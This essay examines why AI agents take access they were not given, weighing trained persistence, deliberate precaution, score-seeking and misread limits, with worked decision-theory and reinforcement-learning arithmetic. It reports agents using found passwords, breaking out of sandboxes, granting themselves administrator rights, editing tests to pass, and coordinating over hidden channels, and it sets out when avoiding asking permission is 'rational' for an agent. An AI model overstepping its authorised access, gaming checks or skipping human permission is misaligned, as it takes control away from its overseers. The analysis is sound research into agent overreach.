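# Why AI agents take access they were not given: trained persistence or deliberate precaution?

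## What is the disagreement about?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or opening files, with a language model choosing each step. Agents sometimes take or use access, tools or systems beyond what their task authorised, such as passwords or permissions they were not given. This is called overreach. Several companies' agents have done it, and people who study them disagree about why.

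Taking access that was not given can be a small act, as in this invented case. A programmer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a failing test, a short piece of code that checks whether the order page can read from the shop's database. When the agent runs the test, the database refuses the connection. While looking through the project's files, the agent comes across an administrator's password in an old settings file. It uses the password to log in to the database and look through it. It then finds and corrects the fault, a misspelt account name in the test itself, and the test passes. It could have made this fix without logging in. The programmer later reads the log and wonders why the agent used the password.

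The log would look the same under several explanations of the agent's behavior. The agent may have thought the repair might need administrator rights and obtained them early. It may have been refused access and tried the next available option, as it does after every refusal. It may have aimed only to turn "fail" into "pass" and chosen the method most likely to do that. Or it may have assumed that a password in the project's own files was there for it to use.

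### How an agent works, and what limits it

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. They turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that gives it a task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. This repeats until the model stops or is interrupted. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory, and it may last minutes or days.

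Two kinds of limit apply to an agent's actions, and they are easy to confuse. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) separates technical permission, which is what the system allows, from delegation, which is the work someone has assigned. An engineer who can restart another team's service and does so without being asked has caused an incident, even though the system allowed it. Kanchi writes P for the set of actions the system permits and D for the smaller set that the agent's instructions assign to it. A violation is any action in P but outside D that changes the state of something.

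The programmer's case needs a wider definition than that, because her agent changed nothing in the database and its own account lacked an administrator's rights until it picked up the password. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, also count reading from places they listed in advance as sensitive, which comes closer to her case. Overreach covers both, along with cases where the agent got around a technical barrier. The usual barrier is a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where developers run agents to contain their mistakes.

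Much of the argument about where an agent's tendencies come from concerns reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and is adjusted so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final result, such as whether the tests pass in a coding task, and not on how the model reached it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that judging only the final state leaves the steps in between unconstrained.

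One known consequence is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. For example, a model might write the expected answers into the program instead of making the program compute them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into those where the scoring rule is faulty and those where the rule is reasonable but the surroundings contain a gap, though it describes the line between them as fuzzy. Reward hacking overlaps with overreach but is not the same thing. An agent can write in the expected answers without leaving the files it was working on, and the agent in the shop overreached even though it repaired its test honestly.

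Many current models also produce text as they reason, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. If the programmer could read her agent's chain of thought and found "I may need administrator rights later", she would have some evidence of deliberate precaution. It would not be proof, since a model's written reasons may differ from whatever produced its behaviour.

### Four candidate explanations

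Precautionary acquisition is taking access before it is needed because the agent judges that the task may later require it. "Judges" can mean only that information about what the task requires changes what the agent does, which need not imply a mind like a person's. If the agent at the shop logged in as a precaution, a note that the fault was in the test file would have removed its reason for doing so.

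Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, offer an explanation of this general kind. They gave agents tasks with six tools each, three with modest powers and three with broad ones, any of which could do the job. When a modest tool failed for a temporary reason, such as a connection error, many agents switched to a broad one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the failures created "capability uncertainty", or doubt about whether the modest tools could do the task. That may be right, but an agent that tried the next tool after each failure, without judging what the task needed, could produce the same record of tool use.

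Such an agent would have a persistence habit: a trained tendency to keep trying past obstacles that does not depend on weighing whether the next step is needed or allowed. A plumber who will not go home until the tap is fixed is persistent, but he has a persistence habit only if he would also break through a neighbour's wall without considering whether that was necessary or allowed. Developers want persistence itself. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the tendency to keep working until a task is complete, and notes that developers install it on purpose, through prompts and through training on long tasks. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop at a sandbox barrier and return to the user, whereas a newer one often kept trying.

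An agent acting out of habit can reason at length, and cleverly, about how to get past a barrier without ever asking whether it should. *The Troy Moment* (2026) lists what an agent might do when it has no legitimate route left: stop, refer the problem to someone, reinterpret the constraint, or continue. According to the habit account, the agent continues without seriously considering the other options. *Just Do It!?* (2025) uses the phrase "blind goal-directedness" for a closely related tendency to pursue goals regardless of whether they are feasible or safe.

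Another possibility is score-directed reasoning, in which an agent deliberately chooses whatever seems likely to get the task marked as passed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents faced a test that contradicted the written specification for their program. One of them edited the test file, and its reasoning included the line "If the task isn't accepted, I fail the evaluation." That reasoning was deliberate, but it wasn't about securing access for a future need. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have wanted mainly to understand how their work would be scored. A score-directed agent should care a great deal about what the grader can see. If the shop's agent had expected to lose marks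 for an unauthorised login, it would have had a reason to leave the password alone or to hide that it had used it.

The remaining explanation is that the agent may mistakenly think it has permission, or may have forgotten an instruction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. Anthropic, as quoted by Kanchi, said the models acted under a "false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope", though this is a developer's interpretation of its own models. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long attempts, so an agent that respected a limit in the first hour may no longer follow it in the tenth.

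### Why two explanations are too few

Most commentators say AI agents take access they were not given either because they plan ahead or because they cannot stop trying. Some articles give both explanations. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* opens by warning that an agent "may decide" that breaking rules is worth the payoff, then attributes the same incidents to a "programmed instinct" to look for another way through.

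The choice between trained persistence and deliberate precaution combines three questions. The first is whether the agent reasons at all before it takes the access. The second is whether it reasons about what the task may need or about what will earn a pass. The third is whether it knows that the access is off limits. Score-directed reasoning differs from precaution on the second question, and the mistaken-limits explanation depends on the third. An agent that is wrong about its permissions may have reasoned beforehand or may have acted from trained persistence.

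Ruling out trained persistence does not establish deliberate precaution, or vice versa, because there are other possible explanations. Suppose an agent's chain of thought shows it comparing options before it takes a credential. That counts against a persistence habit, but the agent may have been comparing its chances of a passing mark. Or suppose an agent takes access for which it had no conceivable use. That seems to count against precaution, but the agent may have believed the access was its own.

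The label "reward hacking" does not settle the matter either, because it describes how an agent got a score, not whether it did so knowingly. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes reward hacking as typically blind, with the model unaware that it is departing from what people expect. It contrasts this with cases where a model recognises a constraint and constructs a justification for breaking it. But the agents in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* rarely denied that their test contradicted the specification, and several cheated anyway.

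The explanations can also combine. OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to an internal channel, while the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Confusion about which instruction applied seems to have given the model its aim, and persistence kept it working toward that aim. Training could have produced the behavior each of the four explanations describes, so attributing the behavior to training doesn't help much to choose among them. Where a tendency came from is also a different question from how it now works.

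### What turns on the answer

The disagreement matters partly because it affects what to expect of more capable agents. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Models that completed at least nine tasks in ten crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of their runs, while the weakest group of models crossed in fewer than 18%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Cao and colleagues kept only tasks that had already tempted trial agents. The difference between models is also hard to interpret, because a model that gets little done has few chances to overstep. *Just Do It!?* likewise found that smaller models looked safer only because they could do less. By contrast, Kanchi found that two newer Claude models never interfered with another agent's work in 100 episodes, while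 earlier models had done so in about nine cases out of ten.

It is hard to predict how either trend will continue without knowing what drives it. If agents overreach because they misread their limits, they should do so less as they get better at reading them. If they overreach out of a habit of persistence, more skilled agents would get through more barriers. If they do it as a precaution, better foresight could increase or reduce overreach, since an agent would see more uses for spare access but also see more clearly when it needed none. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the science is still too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

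Researchers also disagree about whether overreach is evidence of power-seeking, the tendency to gather resources and influence because they are useful for almost any goal. Taking access as a precaution resembles this on a small scale, since the agent takes the access because it may prove useful later. But evidence that an agent borrows one password for one repair and drops it afterwards would not be enough to show that it accumulates power across tasks. A trained habit of persistence is dangerous for other reasons, but it involves no interest in access itself. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, compare agents to the genies of folklore, which grant a wish as worded and not as meant. In their view, the danger comes from the difference between what an instruction says and what the person intended, so an agent can do great harm without wanting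 power or meaning any harm.

The most practical consequence of the disagreement is the choice of remedy. If the agent at the shop misunderstood its limits, the programmer should state them. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the request stated its scope, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when they deleted only that statement. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, agents did not cheat in any of 280 episodes once a single sentence stated which source had priority. Yet *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports, from small samples, that a plain prohibition reduced the forbidden behaviour without preventing it, and that some agents had not forgotten the rules they broke, since they had just quoted them.

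If an agent takes extra access because it reasons about its score, the natural fix is to score how it gets a result as well as the result itself. If it takes access as a precaution, making extra access easy to request when it is needed might be enough. A habit of persistence would probably require different training, which could make the agent less capable. The OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox to publish its results also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, and OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods. If the real fault was a misread instruction, training away that persistence would weaken the agent, and it would still log in with any password it found.

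## When would taking extra access be a rational precaution?

An electrician who comes to look at a dead socket may ask the caretaker for the key to the meter cupboard before she starts work. She may never need it, but the caretaker goes home at noon, and if the fault is in there she will lose the rest of the day without the key. That risk is enough to explain her request, without supposing that she likes collecting keys or can't stop herself.

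In the strongest version of the precaution account, an agent uses a password early because it is unsure what its task will involve and expects access to be harder to get later. It has no interest in access for its own sake. "Rational" here means only that the agent picks whatever serves its aims best on average, given what it believes. A choice can be rational in that sense and still be overreach, because the agent took the access without asking.

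### What access is worth before the agent needs it

Suppose an agent has the job of moving a shop's order records into a new database. It could get administrator access at the start, which would take 3 minutes, or wait to see whether the job requires it. If the job never does, waiting loses no time. If it does, the move stalls halfway, and the agent loses 20 minutes undoing its work and starting again.

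Let p be the probability that the job needs the access. Waiting then leads to an average loss of 20p, so taking the access now is better when 3 < 20p, or p > 0.15. At p = 0.3, the average loss is 3 for taking the access and 6 for waiting. At p = 0.05, it is still 3 for taking the access but only 1 for waiting.

The agent gives up 3 to get an option, the ability to do something later without committing to it. Option value is what that ability is worth before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Here it is 20p, the average loss the option prevents. At p = 0.3 the option is worth 6, more than the 3 the agent gives up, even though the agent will leave it unused seven times in ten. So a log in which an agent takes a credential and never uses it is not evidence against precaution.

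This conclusion depends heavily on the 20. If the agent could get the access just as easily halfway through the job, the expected loss from waiting would be 3p, which is never more than 3, so there would be no point in taking it early. Taking access early makes sense as a precaution only when something will make it harder to get later, as happens to the electrician when the caretaker goes home. This makes it harder to explain as a precaution why the agent repairing a test logged in to the shop's database, because the password was in a settings file and would still have been there ten minutes later.

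The 3 must also include everything else the agent counts against taking the access. Someone may notice the login and stop the run, and the agent may give some weight to the limit itself. If these add r to the 3, the threshold for p rises from 3/20 to (3 + r)/20. With r = 5 the agent should take the access only when p is above 0.4, and with r above 17 it should never take it. Harm to other people, such as the programmer who must change the password afterwards, enters the sum only if the agent gives it weight, so an agent could do this arithmetic perfectly and still do more harm than good.

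### Asking first

In practice, the agent often has a third option, which is to ask whether the job needs the access. Suppose that asking carries a loss of 1 and settles the question. The agent then incurs the further loss of 3 only if the answer is yes, so the average loss from asking is 1 + 3p.

| Probability that the job needs the access | Take it now | Wait | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 1.15 |
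| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 16 | 3.4 |

At p = 0.3, asking is better than both other options. With these costs, it is the best choice whenever p is between about 0.06 and 0.67, that is, whenever the agent is in real doubt.

The value of information is how much learning something before a choice improves the expected result. At p = 0.3, the agent's best choice without the answer means losing 3. If it could learn the answer for free, it would lose 3 only three times in ten, or 0.9 on average. The answer is therefore worth 2.1, and the agent should ask as long as asking would lose it less than that. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) relates the value of information to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning one that chooses the action with the best probability-weighted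 result. Such an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway.

It is therefore hard to explain why a careful agent would never ask, but one possible reason is that it would lose too much by waiting for a reply. If the user has gone to bed and the agent would lose 5 by waiting, then at p = 0.3 its total loss is 5.9 if it asks and 3 if it takes the access. So a single failure to ask when nobody was likely to answer is very weak evidence about whether the agent was being careful.

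Or the agent may expect a refusal. Good's theorem covers information that doesn't change the agent's options, but asking for permission can change them, because taking the access after a refusal is worse for the agent than taking it without asking. An agent that wants the access whatever the answer has a reason not to ask. Not asking is rational in this case, but the agent is avoiding a limit on its access, so the comparison with the electrician no longer holds.

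The remaining possibility is that the agent isn't weighing these downsides at all. Making it easier to ask for access would test this. If somebody is available to answer at once and is unlikely to refuse, an agent acting from precaution should ask more often and take less. If it keeps taking access at the same rate, precaution is a poor explanation for its behavior.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

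The costs in that example are invented, so it doesn't show whether real tasks often reward early access. An older argument, originally about highly capable future AI systems, suggests that they do. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that acquiring resources was one of these. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so its harmless goal gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks.

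Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, turned this into a general thesis about goals, known as instrumental convergence. An agent wants its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals as means to them. Bostrom claims that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental ones, because those help with almost any final goal.

A mathematical version came from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simple models of a world as a set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and it stands for a goal. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state as the best result it could obtain from there,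 averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for starting in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

To illustrate the definition, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end collects the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. If the agent can settle in the better of two states, it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

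Turner and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. The core of the proof can be shown with a fork whose left branch leads to two places and whose right branch leads to two matching places plus a third. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching places makes right better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right. Some reward functions that favour right have no such partner, so more of them favour right than left.

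They limit their results to optimal policies in finite models, and learned policies are rarely optimal. More power also doesn't always make a choice better. They describe a small environment where one route gives the agent more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best route for only a third of goals.

### From an unknown goal to an unknown task

None of this yet applies to an agent repairing a test, which knows its goal because someone has just stated it. But it may not know what achieving that goal will require. The fault could be in the test file, the database, or the network between them, and the agent would need different tools for each.

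The same mathematics can be applied to this second kind of ignorance. Call each possible demand d, and let q(d) be the probability the agent gives it. Let V(s, d) be the best result the agent can reach from position s if d is the real demand. The value of position s is then the sum of q(d) × V(s, d) over all the demands. This sum has the same form as Turner and colleagues' average over goals the agent might have, but it averages over things a single goal might require. A position from which the agent could meet more of the demands has a higher value. The database example is the smallest case, with one demand that calls for administrator rights and one that does not.

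The substitution goes beyond their theorem and changes what one can conclude. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about the same work, warns that the results describe a regularity across different goals and don't tell anyone when to seek power for their own. But an agent that averages over its own doubts is making a single decision, and an expected-utility maximiser should base that decision on the average. In this respect, the task version is better justified than the original.

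In another respect, the case for taking extra access is weaker, because the swap argument counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, as if nothing were known about the agent's goal. An agent told to "fix this failing test" knows that some demands are likely and most others are implausible, so the sum may favour one particular tool and give no support to collecting access in general. The argument applies better to vaguer and longer assignments, where the agent knows less about what it will need.

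Extra access is also of little value as a precaution unless the agent will know more about what the task requires by the time it has to use that access. If the agent would never find out whether the fault was in the database, access to repair the database would help only if the agent were willing to use it on a guess. The precaution account therefore fits long tasks better than short ones, because the agent learns what a long task requires as it works.

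### Objections to the argument from many goals

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that it isn't always rational to pursue what would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he probably wouldn't try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Having more options can also be a burden, since the agent has to spend effort choosing among them. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery.

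A defender of the precaution account can accept all of this. The cost of pursuit is the 3 in the worked example, and the milk errand is a task with p close to zero, so the arithmetic already favours waiting. One might add that a software agent can pick up credentials easily, so the 3 will usually be small. Gallow's answer is that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that costs are low means assuming something about what the agent wants. Whether an unauthorised login costs an agent anything beyond the seconds it takes depends on how much weight its training has led it to give to limits, and decision theory can't determine that weight.

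Gallow's formal results are more mixed than the title of his paper suggests. He supposes that an agent's desires come at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision, the agent is then as likely to prefer any one action as any other, so it has no general tendency to seek resources. But in a sequence of decisions, Gallow concludes, such agents do lean towards choices that allow more choices later. In his "Take or Wait?" case, the agent can accept today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and nothing to tell them apart in advance, the first is the best only one time in five, so the agent will probably wait.

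He denies that this is a bias towards power or safety. If an agent can play Russian roulette again each time it survives, playing offers more possible choices than declining, which ends the game, so the same reasoning favours pulling the trigger. Similarly, using a password to log in as an administrator opens up further moves, but if the programmer sees the login and shuts the agent down, it has no moves left.

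Tarsney defends a modest version of the thesis that Gallow attacks. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent can reach, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. One position gives more power than another if its set contains all of the other's lotteries and some additional ones. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the position with more power. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can get a little more of whatever it wants, the agent is almost certain to pick the position with more power.

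Gallow had said that, on some definitions, the claim that power is useful is a tautology and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what an agent will give up for power. When the larger set extends the smaller in every direction, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. The precaution account depends on this willingness to accept risk. The same results cover gathering information, which can only add to what an agent is able to do if the agent gives up nothing to get it.

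Tarsney then limits his own conclusion. Real choices nearly always close some possibilities while opening others, so neither option's set of possibilities contains the other's. He proves that without knowing more about an agent's goals, nobody can rank all positions by power in a way that predicts its choices. The proof compares two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one disastrous outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to avoid it, because its chance in the second is 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

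Unauthorised access is usually a trade of this sort. The agent gains the use of the database but risks the user's trust, the rest of the run, and perhaps the work already done. Its new set of possibilities does not contain the old one, so the theorems about larger sets don't apply, and whether the access is rational depends on the particular costs and probabilities. Tarsney similarly notes that where pursuing power on a large scale is risky and costly, as in most of human life, the convergence thesis may be of relatively little use in predicting what agents will do. He also allows that an agent might simply be averse to seeking power, even where power would serve its goals, which would correspond to a large r in the worked example.

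Thorstad (2024) is more sceptical still, arguing in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. But the precaution account could hold even if every general theorem about power failed. It requires only that some tasks leave an agent in doubt, and that lacking access when it is needed has serious consequences in some of them. Because the account is less general than the older argument, it cannot show that agents will take spare access as a rule.

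### What the account predicts

If agents take extra access as a precaution, they should take more of it when they are less sure what a task involves. The incentive depends on the chance of needing the access, so an agent that is certain to need administrator rights has every reason to get them early. But most tasks, on their obvious reading, need no extra access, so doubt raises that chance from near zero. A fuller description of the job should then reduce overreach, even if it includes nothing about what the agent may access.

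An agent that takes extra access as a rational precaution should do so less often when it requires more effort or carries more risk. A slow login procedure should discourage it, and so should a warning that someone reviews every use of the credential. The warning is the better test, because an agent with a persistence habit might also avoid a slow login if a quicker route were open. A warning that doesn't obstruct the agent should matter only if the agent weighs consequences. A score-directed agent would weigh only the consequences that could affect its score.

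Precautionary acquisition should also occur before anything has gone wrong, whereas a persistence habit needs an obstacle to trigger it. In the worked example, the whole benefit comes from having the access before the job stalls. Self-Aware Systems likewise predicts that agents will prefer to get resources sooner, because they can then use them for longer. Access that an agent takes after a refusal is harder to interpret, because the refusal may have raised its estimate of p. Yang and colleagues gave roughly this explanation for their agents' switch to broader tools after temporary failures. Early acquisition also has a rival explanation, because an agent that believes a password is there for its use has no reason to wait for trouble either.

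Finally, an agent should stop acquiring access once it learns that the access is useless. When p is zero, the agent loses 3 by taking access and nothing by waiting. This prediction does not extend to giving back access it already has, because the agent has already taken that loss and may lose nothing more by keeping an unused credential.

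## How could reinforcement learning produce a habit of pressing on?

Reinforcement learning could produce a habit of pressing on if many thousands of graded attempts made trying another way in the agent's most likely step after any refusal. The agent could then take access without estimating whether its task will need it. This would explain a case that deliberate precaution could not, in which an agent takes access it has good reason to think useless while someone is available to answer its questions.

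### One training update

A developer is training an agent on office tasks, one of which is to complete a sales spreadsheet from a file on a shared drive. Somebody forgot to give the agent access to the drive, and the developer hasn't noticed. The task is therefore impossible to complete by the permitted means.

The training software runs the task eight times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. In two of them, the agent finds a staff member's login, opens the drive with it and fills in the right figures. In five, it runs out of time or makes the figures up. In the last, it reports that it cannot do the task because it cannot reach the file. The grader checks only whether the spreadsheet matches the correct one, so the two attempts that used the login score 1 and the other six score 0.

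In a common form of this training, the software then judges each attempt against the rest of its group. An attempt's advantage is the amount by which its reward r beats the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each workaround has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and every other attempt, including both the honest report and the invented figures, has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The software adjusts the model to make the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

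Now let the developer give the honest report half marks. The mean rises to 0.3125 and the standard deviation falls slightly, to 0.428.

| Attempt | Advantage if the honest report scores 0 | Advantage if it scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised workaround (2 attempts) | +1.73 | +1.60 |
| Honest report (1 attempt) | −0.58 | +0.44 |
| Other failures (5 attempts) | −0.58 | −0.73 |

The update now makes honest reports more likely, but it still favours the workaround by a wide margin, because the grader cannot distinguish a borrowed login from a permitted one. Half marks also let the agent get 0.5 by reporting that a hard task is impossible, unless the grader can identify which tasks are impossible.

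An impossible task with no workaround does not reinforce a habit of pressing on, because all eight attempts score 0 and none is better than the average. But if one of the eight passes by finding a workaround, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65. The rarer the workaround, the more strongly each success pushes the model towards it.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard reinforcement training could cut models' rate of declining to answer by more than 80%, so that they confidently answered mathematics problems that had no answer. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models largely recovered the ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The experiment suggests that training can make models less likely to report that they can't do a task, but it doesn't show what an agent with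 tools would do instead, because these models had no barrier to get past.

### Which steps get the credit

The software uses the advantage A of the whole attempt to update the model one step at a time. For each step a that the agent took after a history h of earlier steps and results, it raises or lowers log π(a | h), where π(a | h) is the probability the model gives to that step. The size of the change depends on A, which in the simplest version is the same for every step. This method therefore does little to solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps earned the reward.

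Suppose the agent also copied a second login in both passing attempts but never used it. The update would reinforce that copying at +1.73 each time, just as it reinforces using the login that opened the drive.

Other attempts can correct this. If the agent copied a spare login in one of the two passes and three of the six failures, the pushes cancel, since 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 is about zero. But if it did so in both passes and only one failure, the total is about +2.9. Over many tasks, the accidental associations should cancel out, leaving the systematic ones. For example, an agent that keeps searching after a refusal will collect more spare logins, and it will also pass more often because it eventually finds a login that works. Training then reinforces collecting logins, even though it was the searching that led to the passes. This could produce an agent that takes access for which it has no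 conceivable use.

In a passage that the forum user Jayjader quotes, OpenAI describes a bug in training that rewarded superficial use of web tools. GPT-5.1 came to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This shows that a pointless action can become routine when it is rewarded, though here the bug rewarded the tool use directly, not because it led up to a correct answer.

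Training may also leave out the penalties that would give a model reason to calculate whether a precaution is worthwhile. The spreadsheet grader does not penalize effort or risk, both of which the agent in the database example had to weigh. On these eight attempts, a model that has learned to borrow a login only when the task needs it could earn the same rewards as one that has learned to borrow a login after every refusal.

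Nothing in the training update guarantees that an agent will learn the cruder rule, though proponents of the habit account can argue that it will. Real tasks usually limit an agent's time or number of steps, so an agent that collects every login it finds will sometimes run out and fail. Training can therefore teach an agent to judge what a task needs, but it doesn't similarly teach what the task allows unless the grader looks for violations. The most likely result may be an agent with a fair sense of when a workaround is useful and very little sense of when it is forbidden.

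### Does the model learn to pursue reward?

Alex Turner, whose theorems on power came up in the last section, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a developer rewards an agent for picking up trash, Turner says, the reward strengthens the routines that led to it, such as those for recognising trash, seeking it and putting it away. He says the agent does not learn from the reward how good it is to have the trash put away, and he argued against describing the agent as wanting the reward.

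He concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also concludes that, because reward's effect is to change the agent's processing, it is not best understood as a utility function, which rates how good each outcome is.

The image of a groove suits the habit account well, but Turner's argument does not determine which groove forms. The update strengthens whatever led the agent to take the login that produced a pass, whether that was the reasoning "I may need this later" or simply trying the next option. The argument removes the need to suppose that an agent is after reward, but it does not favor persistence over precaution, or the reverse.

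The opposing view is that training does teach models to pursue reward, or at least whatever looks like a high score. A routine for working out what the grader checks helps with every graded task, unlike a routine for finding trash. Language models have also already been trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it can strengthen relevant thoughts that are already there.

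Schoen and Nitishinskaya's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) provides some evidence for this. They studied part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. During that period, the model's chains of thought increasingly mentioned how its work might be rewarded, graded or watched. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase, because these mentions also became more frequent in a setting where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

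In the same work, the rate of misaligned actions in the test scenarios fluctuated with no clear net change in several cases, and successful reward hacking in the training tasks stayed very low. These results count against the simple view that thinking about reward leads to misconduct. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that it may be hard to tell whether a model pursues a score for its own sake or as a means to something else. Turner's claim is about pursuing a score for its own sake, so a model that thinks constantly about graders does not refute it. But the difference may not matter much for explaining overreach, because either kind of model would take a password if that looked like the way to pass.

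Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, expects something close to this. Speaking for himself in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the default prediction is that an AI will take opportunities to reward hack and "seek reward as much as possible" within the period its training covers. He guessed that developers might train on attempts lasting "a week or a month at most".

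Shah made his prediction while explaining why he doubts that training will by default produce AIs with ambitious, long-term goals such as taking over the world. He acknowledged that habits learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and said he knew of no argument that rules this out. His prediction fits score-directed reasoning better than a persistence habit, because an AI seeking a high score should stop when pressing on would lower it. The prediction also allows for precaution within a single attempt. If a task lasts a week, access taken on Monday may help the agent succeed on Friday, and training would then reinforce taking it. Access that becomes useful only after the attempt has ended earns no reward, so this kind of training gives an agent no direct reason to save passwords for later tasks.

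### What developers have seen in training

The most detailed public account of such training is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which covers the models behind the July attack. Some of their training tasks were impossible by accident. One, given to an agent in May, closely resembled the invented spreadsheet. It required files from the internet, but the sandbox blocked access to them. The agent reasoned at length about other ways to reach the files and tried, without success, to break through a shared service. Another task told an agent to give a social-media post a particular time stamp, although the interface offered no way to set one. That agent explored its environment, gave itself full administrator rights and changed the time, and it received a positive reward.

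OpenAI later searched its training records and found that cheating had become more common over the runs that led to the incident. The models had also probed systems outside the task more often, particularly where the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. They were also learning to communicate with one another through improvised channels. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

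One would expect these trends if training was strengthening a habit of pressing on, but also if the models were simply becoming more capable, since a better hacker finds more gaps even if its inclination to look for them stays the same. An ablation, which would repeat the training without the tasks that rewarded overreach and compare the results, could separate the two explanations. Developers rarely publish ablations of their large training runs, and OpenAI's account gives only rates over the course of training. OpenAI also already knew what the models had gone on to do when it looked for these behaviours.

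OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says only that the reinforcement of complex cheating "may have contributed" to the later conduct. Huckins makes a stronger claim in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, for MIT Technology Review, writing that the models "had been inadvertently trained to cheat". Eric Wallace of OpenAI's alignment team told her that for almost every worrying behaviour in the evaluation, the team had found a related one in training. That match is useful, but a team searching records of millions of attempts would probably find some precedent for most things an agent does.

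No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to find and use the board. OpenAI describes the problem as one of difficult tasks "without a safe exit", which is the position of the agent whose honest report scores 0.

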